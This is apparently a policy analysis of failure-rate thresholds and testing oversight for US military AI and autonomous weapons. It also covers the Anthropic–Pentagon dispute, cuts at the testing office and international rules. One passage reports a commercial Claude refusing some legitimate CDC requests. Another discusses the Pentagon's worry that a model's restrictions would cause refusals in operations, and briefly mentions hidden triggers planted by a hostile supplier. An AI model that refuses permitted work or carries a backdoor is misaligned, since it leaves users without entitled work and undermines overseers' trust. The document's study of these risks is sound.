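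Two reasonable officials could therefore require very different tests. Suppose the Army expects the drone to take part in 500 engagements. An official who would accept an average of one wrongful engagement among them would set the limit at 1 in 500. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes about 1,500 trials without a failure. An official who chose the stricter limit worked out earlier, about 1 in 10,000, would need about 30,000 trials at the same confidence. If "sufficient" meant 80% confidence, the first official would need about 800. All of these tests seem compatible with the directive.

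The 2023 directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon thus treated thresholds as a research question at the time. Its manual on AI testing, issued in 2024, contains no such thresholds.

The same under secretary oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI, the matching instruction covers only requirements for carrying out the department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be reliable. Nobody has the explicit task of writing a testable failure limit for the AI itself, so the task defaults to the service that states the requirement.

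The directive covers weapons as different as a torpedo and an armed drone, which is a good reason not to put a single error threshold in it. But it could require the three approving officials to record the failure rate they accept, the conditions in which it applies and the confidence level of the evidence. Their successors could then tell whether an updated weapon still meets the standard that justified approval.

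It is also arguable whether the definition of an error covers misidentified targets. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". In the Minab school strike, whoever approved the target presumably intended to hit that building but was wrong about what it was. A program that excluded such cases would measure how well a weapon hits what its users choose, but not how often bad information leads them to choose the wrong target.

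### Two deadlines in 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, on June 5, 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as central to a dispute over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in strikes. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need updating but not replacing.

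No updated directive seems to have appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest available, but parts of it are out of date. For example, it still refers programs to the manual for the old joint requirements system.

The memorandum set a second deadline, October 3, for standard methods of testing AI in national security. It is unclear whether officials met it, because they could have done so without releasing anything. They had to submit the methods to two White House officials for review, at whatever classification was appropriate, but had to publish them only "where appropriate".

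The Pentagon handles its part of that task through the director of the National Security Agency, and the memorandum does not mention DOT&E. The agency is a more obvious choice for testing whether an enemy can tamper with or steal a model than for deciding how many trials are needed to show that a drone can tell a tank from a truck. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

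NSPM-11 defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended conditions. Neither definition includes the numbers needed for testing, so those must come from elsewhere. The memorandum requires both "rigorous" testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so an updated directive could be stricter or looser and still comply.

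A Senate panel has approved its own rules (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today, 2026), but for now the senior review is department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

### Cuts at the independent testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and put its senior executives on leave. It said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

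GAO has since published the number of authorized civilian positions before and after the order.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessments | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

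By January 2026 the office had recovered to about half its earlier size. The letter from members of Congress cites a higher starting figure of 126, also from GAO, which would make the initial cut about three-quarters instead of two-thirds. The office had also relied on 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The order allowed it to request contractors again after 60 days.

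DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so staffing does not explain all of the decline. According to another letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, DOT&E dropped the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to supplement or replace part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet.

The workload per person rose even though the list got shorter. The office had about three programs for every civilian position before the order and nearly six just after it. In January 2026 it had about four, if the list stayed at 173 programs. These ratios leave out the contractors, who did much of the technical analysis, so the real increase was probably larger.

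The officers who assess individual programs told GAO for its June 2026 audit that, after the changes, they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. Cuts to secure offices made classified programs harder to oversee. The officers also worried that the services might use the middle tier route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. But GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

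Congress has so far kept most of the operational testing budget. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the research volume of the 2027 budget request, lists $348.7 million for the account in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026. For 2027, the department asked for $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds. That would save about $236 million compared with 2025, less than the savings promised in the order.

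The same request would increase the total research budget by 63%, so operational testing oversight would fall from about $1.60 of every $1,000 in research spending to about 33 cents. A fiscal year 2026 law already required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties. The Pentagon may consider $112.4 million enough for a smaller office, but as of May 2026 it had given no analysis to justify the reorganization, according to the congressional letter.

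Under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E develops test standards for autonomous weapons, including standards for retesting after changes and for collecting data once the weapons are fielded. Some of these duties may come only from department policy. Read literally, the order to eliminate every "non-statutory" function would cover those duties, even though no other office is assigned them.

### Waivers from the Barrier Removal Board

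The Barrier Removal Board, part of Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, can waive only requirements that are not set by law, so it cannot cancel the operational testing that Congress requires for major programs. But most AI-specific testing rules come from department manuals and directives, including those on independent test data, model cards and monitoring after fielding. The board's authority seems to cover all of these and, as written, Directive 3000.09 as well.

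Some waivers would be reasonable. The AI testing manual's data rules were not written for language models, so a reviewer who applied them to one could delay a program to collect evidence that means little. A full set of fresh test data is also excessive for a change to the color of a warning light.

It would be much more dangerous for the board to waive the independent test data for a new recognizer, because that would remove the best evidence of whether the system met the threshold. If the remaining test data were mostly near copies of the training data, as in the earlier example, a system that fails 10% of the time could seem to meet an unchanged 5% limit.

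There appears to be no public record of how often the board has waived a testing rule. The board could reduce the danger of waivers by recording which evidence each one removes and naming the official who accepts the added risk.

### The AI office under the research chief

The Pentagon's AI office has the main responsibility for developing and deploying AI across the department, and Directive 3000.09 also requires it to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons. In August 2025 the Pentagon had the office start reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026. Before that, it reported to the deputy secretary.

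The Pentagon's research chief is now responsible for getting AI into use quickly, for overseeing developmental testing of autonomous weapons, and for one of the three approvals before their formal development. This could help settle disputes between the people who buy models and the people who write testing guidance, since they now have the same boss. But it also gives the official who would have to answer for a slow rollout a large say in how demanding the early tests are. The fielding review is a partial safeguard because the research chief has no vote in it.

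The GAO audit looked at how the department carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department's AI office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies are supposed to apply it. As of February 2026, the department had 378 reported uses of AI. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including some for target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes their answers.

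Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. This last answer is the most relevant to error thresholds, because a limit on the failure rate is hard to enforce after an update or a change of region if nobody is measuring the rate.

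The survey shows that these gaps exist, but ten projects are too few to show how common they are across the department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, when a program may not yet have a monitoring plan.

The AI office's responsible AI division had authority to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those positions were filled in February 2026. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the AI office address its workforce needs and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum where officials settle responsible AI problems. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22.

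### Whether outside review is worth the delay

Reformers argue that DOT&E duplicates the work of the services' own test agencies, and a second review of the same plan and data takes time. When it announced the cuts, the Pentagon said they would return DOT&E to the role Congress intended and give the services and combatant commands "greater trust". Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, partly agreed, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office adds value but is "burdensome", that its scope had expanded over the years, and that scaling it back might make sense.

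Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a base faces 100 attack drones a month. Its current defenses miss 10% of them, and a new AI system would miss 6%. During a six-month review, 24 more drones would get through than if the new system were in use.

But the new system might have a hidden fault that makes it miss 20% of drones, and the base might take a year to notice. If fielded at once, the faulty system would let through 120 more drones over that year than the old defenses. If a review would certainly find the fault, skipping the review is better only when the chance of such a fault is below one in six.

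The service's own testers will find many faults without help, so DOT&E's review is worth its delay only if it finds faults that they would miss or play down. The Pentagon's internal review may have estimated how often that happens, but without its evidence, outsiders cannot check the claim that DOT&E's work was redundant. Critics also have not shown how many serious faults only DOT&E would have found.

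Reformers also want commanders to be responsible for accepting the risk. A commander whose base is under attack knows the alternative to an imperfect system, while a reviewer in Washington may not. The reviewer is also more likely to be blamed for a bad weapon than for one that arrived too late, which is a reason to be overcautious. NSPM-11 likewise makes commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI.

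That is a good argument about who should decide, but the commander still needs a trustworthy measurement. A commander can accept a 6% miss rate, but if the true rate is 20% because the program office left out the difficult trials, the commander has accepted a risk without knowing its size. Some of the risk also falls on people the commander does not answer to, such as civilians near the target.

Critics of the cuts mainly argue that testing needs independent oversight. A program manager whose budget and schedule depend on a pass has a reason to prefer an easy threshold, a favorable scoring rule or a short test. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under Biden, told the magazine that DOT&E is needed to "keep people honest", because the people who built a system may not admit that they tested it badly. He doubted that the Air Force's own test center has enough influence to get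 problems fixed.

Rank affects that influence. GAO, as quoted in the congressional letter, found that DOT&E's senior executives had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. The reorganization eliminated those deputy director positions. A less senior analyst may find the same flaw but have more trouble persuading a general to delay a program because of it.

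Critics also expect the lost expertise to be hard to replace, especially for AI. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, gave the example of choosing a sample of flight tests that is informative but affordable. LaPlante said that these experts cannot be hired "off the street" and that the need for them will grow as weapons use more AI and complex software. Both former officials are defending work they oversaw or relied on, but the statistical problems in testing AI support their point. Someone who treats 1,000 repeated runs as independent trials, or accepts a secret test set full of near copies, can follow the whole test plan and still approve a bad system.

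Reformers could reply that a smaller office can still be independent. A small team could insist that programs fix their scoring rules before the test, record every attempt and keep the test data secret. Those safeguards prevent many of the worst abuses and require few resources. They work less well when the team has no specialist in the system under test, a problem that DOT&E staff reported to GAO.

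### Staffing evidence and error rates

Position counts, budget figures and DOT&E's own oversight list are strong evidence that the office has less capacity. The evidence about how this has affected weapons is much weaker. DOT&E staff told GAO that the cuts increase the risk of units receiving systems with undocumented shortfalls. They are well placed to judge, but they also have an interest in a larger office, and they were describing a risk, not a measured rise in failures.

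No public data compare the failure rates of AI systems fielded before and after May 2025. DOT&E rated about the same share of tests adequate in fiscal year 2025 as in earlier years, but that year ended only four months after the cuts were ordered. Many of the tests would have been planned, and some finished, before the cuts.

Counting the problems that DOT&E reports would not answer the question either. If it finds serious faults in 10% of the programs it examines, it will report about 26 faulty programs from a list of 265, but only about 17 from a list of 173. That decline would look like progress even if no weapon had improved. Outsiders now have trouble even counting the reported problems because DOT&E's annual reports are no longer on its website, although the law still requires an unclassified version for Congress.

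Comparing the programs that DOT&E dropped with those it kept would also be misleading if the dropped programs were the safer ones. The list lost only 92 programs on net, so a rise among them from five with serious faults before the change to nine afterward would not be statistically significant.

The most useful evidence would be failure rates from fielded systems, broken down by version and sent to someone outside the program. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 already requires DOT&E to set the standards for collecting such data. With 45 civilian positions for 173 programs, the office may not have enough people to analyze the data.

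## Whether suppliers, legislatures or treaties should set limits

Under the Pentagon's rules, the service that wants a system decides what failure rate is tolerable, but people outside the Pentagon have also tried to set limits. In 2026 one supplier refused to let its model run fully autonomous weapons, a Senate committee added testing requirements to a draft law, and governments agreed to write international rules. None of these efforts has yet set a tolerable failure rate.

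### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for military use of its model Claude had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

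Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons may one day be critical to national defense. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

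Amodei's claim is about error rates, but he didn't define a failure, report any trials or name a rate he would accept, so a reader can't tell whether Claude falls short by a factor of two or a thousand. The claim is plausible, given how inconsistent AI agents were in the Princeton tests. But it covers both a drone hunting tanks in an empty desert and one flying over a city, which would need very different thresholds. It also concerns frontier models, not the narrower recognition models that many autonomous weapons would probably use.

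Amodei's main worry about surveillance was that AI could assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would do that better, so an error threshold would not address this worry.

### Why the Pentagon wanted every lawful use

Hegseth's January strategy memo required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. According to the court's account of a meeting on February 24, he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by February 27, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

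After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

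The Pentagon also had a practical argument, that a ship under missile attack would have no time to call Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

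Michael also warned in a March memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model could degrade as the company added data. An acceptance test of the original version could not predict either failure. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a deployed model and that the model stays the same until someone replaces it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

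Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing mainly about who decides how the military uses Claude. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Hegseth accepted that the concerns about reliability made sense. The Pentagon's case doesn't depend on Claude being reliable, because a government can insist on the right to use a tool even when using it would be foolish. Being right about the error rate wouldn't give Anthropic authority over military decisions, but a company can decline a sale without that authority.

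Terms that allow "any lawful use" also limit errors only as far as the law does. Directive 3000.09 would still require a senior review of most fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

### Conflicting court rulings

Hegseth made the supply chain designation under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
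|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Later position | Still in effect on September 25 | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

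Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had punished it for public criticism. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that the law concerns covert, hostile acts and that the government can drop a supplier by ordinary means.

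Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

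At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough to justify the supply-risk label (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Unpredictability can't explain excluding only Anthropic, because the models that replaced Claude are unpredictable too, but lack of trust might. Writing for an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

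The designation is not closely matched to the risk of error. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. A mistake by Claude could therefore still end up in a weapon's code.

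In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Those three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the rehearing requests the court denied.

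Neither case requires a judge to decide how often Claude makes mistakes. The outcomes also matter less to the Pentagon in practice than they once did. Vincent reported that by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

### What suppliers and the government can measure

A supplier knows things about its model that a buyer may never learn, including what was in the training data and how earlier versions failed. Some methods for estimating rare failures need the model's internal activations, which a supplier can refuse to share. A supplier's warning about its own product deserves more weight than its praise because a warning can put revenue at risk. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, was worth up to $200 million. However, a reputation for caution may also have commercial value.

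But Anthropic does not know how the Pentagon uses Claude. It cannot see the department's prompts, or even the risk scores that the military version of Claude records for them. Claude's failure rate in use depends on the mix of tasks it is given, which only the department knows.

A supplier also can't control what happens after it refuses. If its model errs in 2% of cases and the military switches to one that errs in 3%, the refusal causes ten more errors per 1,000 decisions. If the military stops using AI for the task, the result depends on how well people do it unaided. When one company refuses, the work mostly moves to competitors, which may set looser terms for equally private reasons and which voters can't remove either.

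The government has the authority to set limits, knows the mission and already does some testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, without Anthropic's supervision, according to the district court. They give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers, but the results are not public.

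There are doubts about the government's capacity and independence. DOT&E has lost about half its civilian positions, and the AI office's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten positions. Michael negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that described the company as a risk. As research chief, he also has one of the three votes at the first senior review of an autonomous weapon. If a program proposed such a weapon using a model from one of Anthropic's competitors, he would help judge its reliability after having pressed for unrestricted use.

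Tests could have settled part of the dispute. The Pentagon feared that Claude's restrictions would make it fail when troops needed it. A similar problem had occurred at a civilian agency in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed it. The Pentagon could give its own version 299 lawful requests, drawn at random from expected use. If Claude refused none, the Pentagon could be 95% confident that the refusal rate was below 1%, and the result would hold until a new version arrived or the mix of requests changed. Such a test could miss a hidden trigger planted by a hostile supplier, but so could a test of any supplier's model. In its official record for the designation, the Pentagon does not discuss why testing would not be enough.

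A contract could also have turned Anthropic's refusal into a threshold. For example, it could have barred Claude from selecting targets on its own "until a government test shows at most 1 wrongful engagement in 1,000, at 95% confidence, in the approved conditions". Such a test would take about 3,000 failure-free trials. The parties would still have to agree on the number, and Anthropic would have to accept that a pass ended its objection. Neither side proposed anything like this in its public statements from February.

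### The draft 2027 defense bill

Congress could set a limit that binds both the Pentagon and its suppliers. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill, which includes a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Today reports that the section largely follows a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The full Senate and the House still have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, before it becomes law.

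The draft would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it. The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each target it selected, which would help investigators work out why it made a mistake.

DOT&E would have to ensure that these systems work as expected against adaptive enemies and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". Like Directive 3000.09, this wording lets whoever applies it decide what failure rate is acceptable. None of the provisions that Arms Control Today describes specifies a rate. The draft does set one absolute limit, a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

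The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This might help identify failures too rare for any single program to recognize. But no one could calculate failure rates from the repository unless programs also reported how often they used each system. For example, a type of drone with 40 failures in 20,000 missions would look worse than one with 10 failures in 1,000 missions if only failures were reported, even though its failure rate would be 0.2% rather than 1%.

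An error limit set in law can outlast a change in Pentagon policy. When the Pentagon dropped its deadline for replacing cluster munitions with high dud rates, the 1% dud-rate limit for exports survived because Congress had enacted it. But no single limit would suit every AI weapon. A 1% limit on errors would ban a missile defense system that misses 2% of incoming missiles, even if the current one misses 10%. Congress would probably do better to require each program to report its own error limit and test results, in a classified annex if necessary.

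### The law of armed conflict

Both the "any lawful use" clause and the Senate draft rely on the law of armed conflict. Its main rules for attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Britain and most other NATO members have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

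Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers must consider, among other things, whether the weapon can be directed at a specific military target. A weapon that can't be is indiscriminate and therefore illegal. This follows from the principle of distinction, under which forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.

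For each attack, planners must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

None of these rules sets an error rate, because they apply to decisions rather than long-run results. A commander who attacks the wrong building after a reasonable check has not necessarily broken the law. For the school in Minab, the legal question is whether someone could feasibly have discovered that the intelligence was out of date, not how many of the other 13,000 targets were correct. What is feasible also varies with the time available, since a planner with a week can check more than a crew with ten seconds.

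The law does not define doubt as a percentage either. If a recognizer reports a 90% probability that a vehicle is military, it is unclear whether the remaining 10% counts as doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where "substantial doubt" remains, but that phrase is no easier to convert into a percentage.

Some people would still read an error limit into the law. A weapon that hit the wrong target nine times in ten would surely be indiscriminate, while one that did so once in a million would not. Reviewers must therefore draw a line between those rates, even if they never write it down. Testing also makes mistakes foreseeable. Suppose tests show that a system picks the wrong target in 2% of attacks and that each mistake kills five civilians on average. The expected toll from mistakes is 0.1 deaths per attack, which is probably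 not excessive for destroying a tank, but over 1,000 attacks it is 100 deaths. Every attack could still pass the legal test, which does not limit the total because it applies to each attack separately.

The strongest objection to a legal error rate is that it could become an allowance. If the law permitted 1% of attacks to hit the wrong target, a commander might skip a 30-second check that would have prevented one of those errors, because the system was still under the limit. The existing rule requires the check whenever it is feasible, however low the system's average error rate. A fixed rate would also ignore differences in conditions, since a system that errs in 1% of attacks at sea may err in 20% in a city. The limit could increase harm by banning a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do. The 100 deaths in the example would be just as lawful, or unlawful, if human analysts had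 made the mistakes.

These objections seem strong enough to reject a single legal threshold, but they don't excuse reviewers from learning the failure rate. A lawyer needs evidence of how often a weapon hits the wrong thing to judge whether it can be directed at a military target. The rate also affects which precautions a commander must take. If a report shows that a recognizer mislabels 12.5% of trucks in snow, a commander who relies on it in snow and skips an available second check will have trouble claiming to have done everything feasible. This gives programs an incentive to withhold such reports, since a commander who never receives one is less accountable. A review that recorded the measured rate and the untested conditions would make ignorance harder to use as an excuse.

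### Who accepts the risk in Britain and NATO

British rules put more weight on naming the person who accepts a risk. The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936 (2024), requires the main parts of the department to appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical and safe use of AI. The most serious risks go to more senior levels. For activities that could kill service personnel or members of the public, the armed forces also appoint "duty holders". They are personally accountable for keeping the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and must stop the activity if they can't.

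"As low as reasonably practicable" is more specific than "minimize failures" because British safety practice attaches numbers to "tolerable". The civilian regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. An engineer can convert such a limit into an error rate. Suppose an armed drone makes 100 training flights a year near a village, and each serious error has a 1% chance of killing a particular resident. The resident's yearly risk then equals the error rate per flight (100 × 0.01 = 1), so that rate can't exceed 1 in 10,000. Even below that limit, the duty holder must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

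These figures are for ordinary work and public safety, and nobody applies them to civilians in a war zone. For combat, JSP 936 lets each program set its own acceptable error rate, as the American rules do. The two countries differ mostly in accountability. The American safety standard described earlier requires a more senior signature for a more serious hazard, whereas a British duty holder stays responsible for as long as the activity continues. The British arrangement suits a model whose error rate can change after an update, although a duty holder without a monitoring team has no more information than anyone else.

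NATO has less authority to set limits. Its AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits members to principles that include reliability and to testing AI within well-defined uses throughout its life, but it does not set an error rate. Each member buys and approves most of its own weapons, though NATO itself acquired a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025 for its military headquarters. Two allies could therefore field the same recognizer with different error limits. If one approved it for a 5% error rate and passed its detections to another that allows only 1%, the second ally would need to know where each detection came from, or it would break its own limit without noticing.

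### The Geneva decision

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a provision.

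That convention already sets error thresholds for another weapon, antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Under its amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail up to 1 time in 100. Testers could then check the 10% and 1% limits separately with 29 and 299 failure-free trials, while checking the combined limit directly would take about 3,000.

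The 2008 treaty that bans most cluster munitions exempts weapons with certain design features, such as fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target. Negotiators chose not to use a failure rate, partly because of the M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct device. Its advertised dud rate was about 1%, but clearance specialists in Lebanon found closer to 10% after the 2006 war. Inspectors can check design features by examining the weapon, without reproducing battlefield conditions.

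An error rate for autonomous weapons would be harder to write into a treaty than either of these. Whether a mine destroys itself depends mostly on its own parts, while a recognizer's error rate depends on the terrain, the civilians nearby and the enemy's camouflage. The treaty would have to define a wrongful engagement and an operational profile that countries with very different wars could accept. Countries would also need a way to check each other's compliance. Few militaries would hand over their secret test data, and an inspector who saw a model tested could not be sure that the same version was still in use a month later.

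Rules about how and where forces use these weapons are easier to agree on and verify. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. A ban on unpredictable weapons is a reliability requirement with no numerical threshold, so each government would still have to decide how much unpredictability is too much. Limits on area and duration would restrict how many mistakes a weapon can make before someone intervenes, even if nobody knows its error rate.
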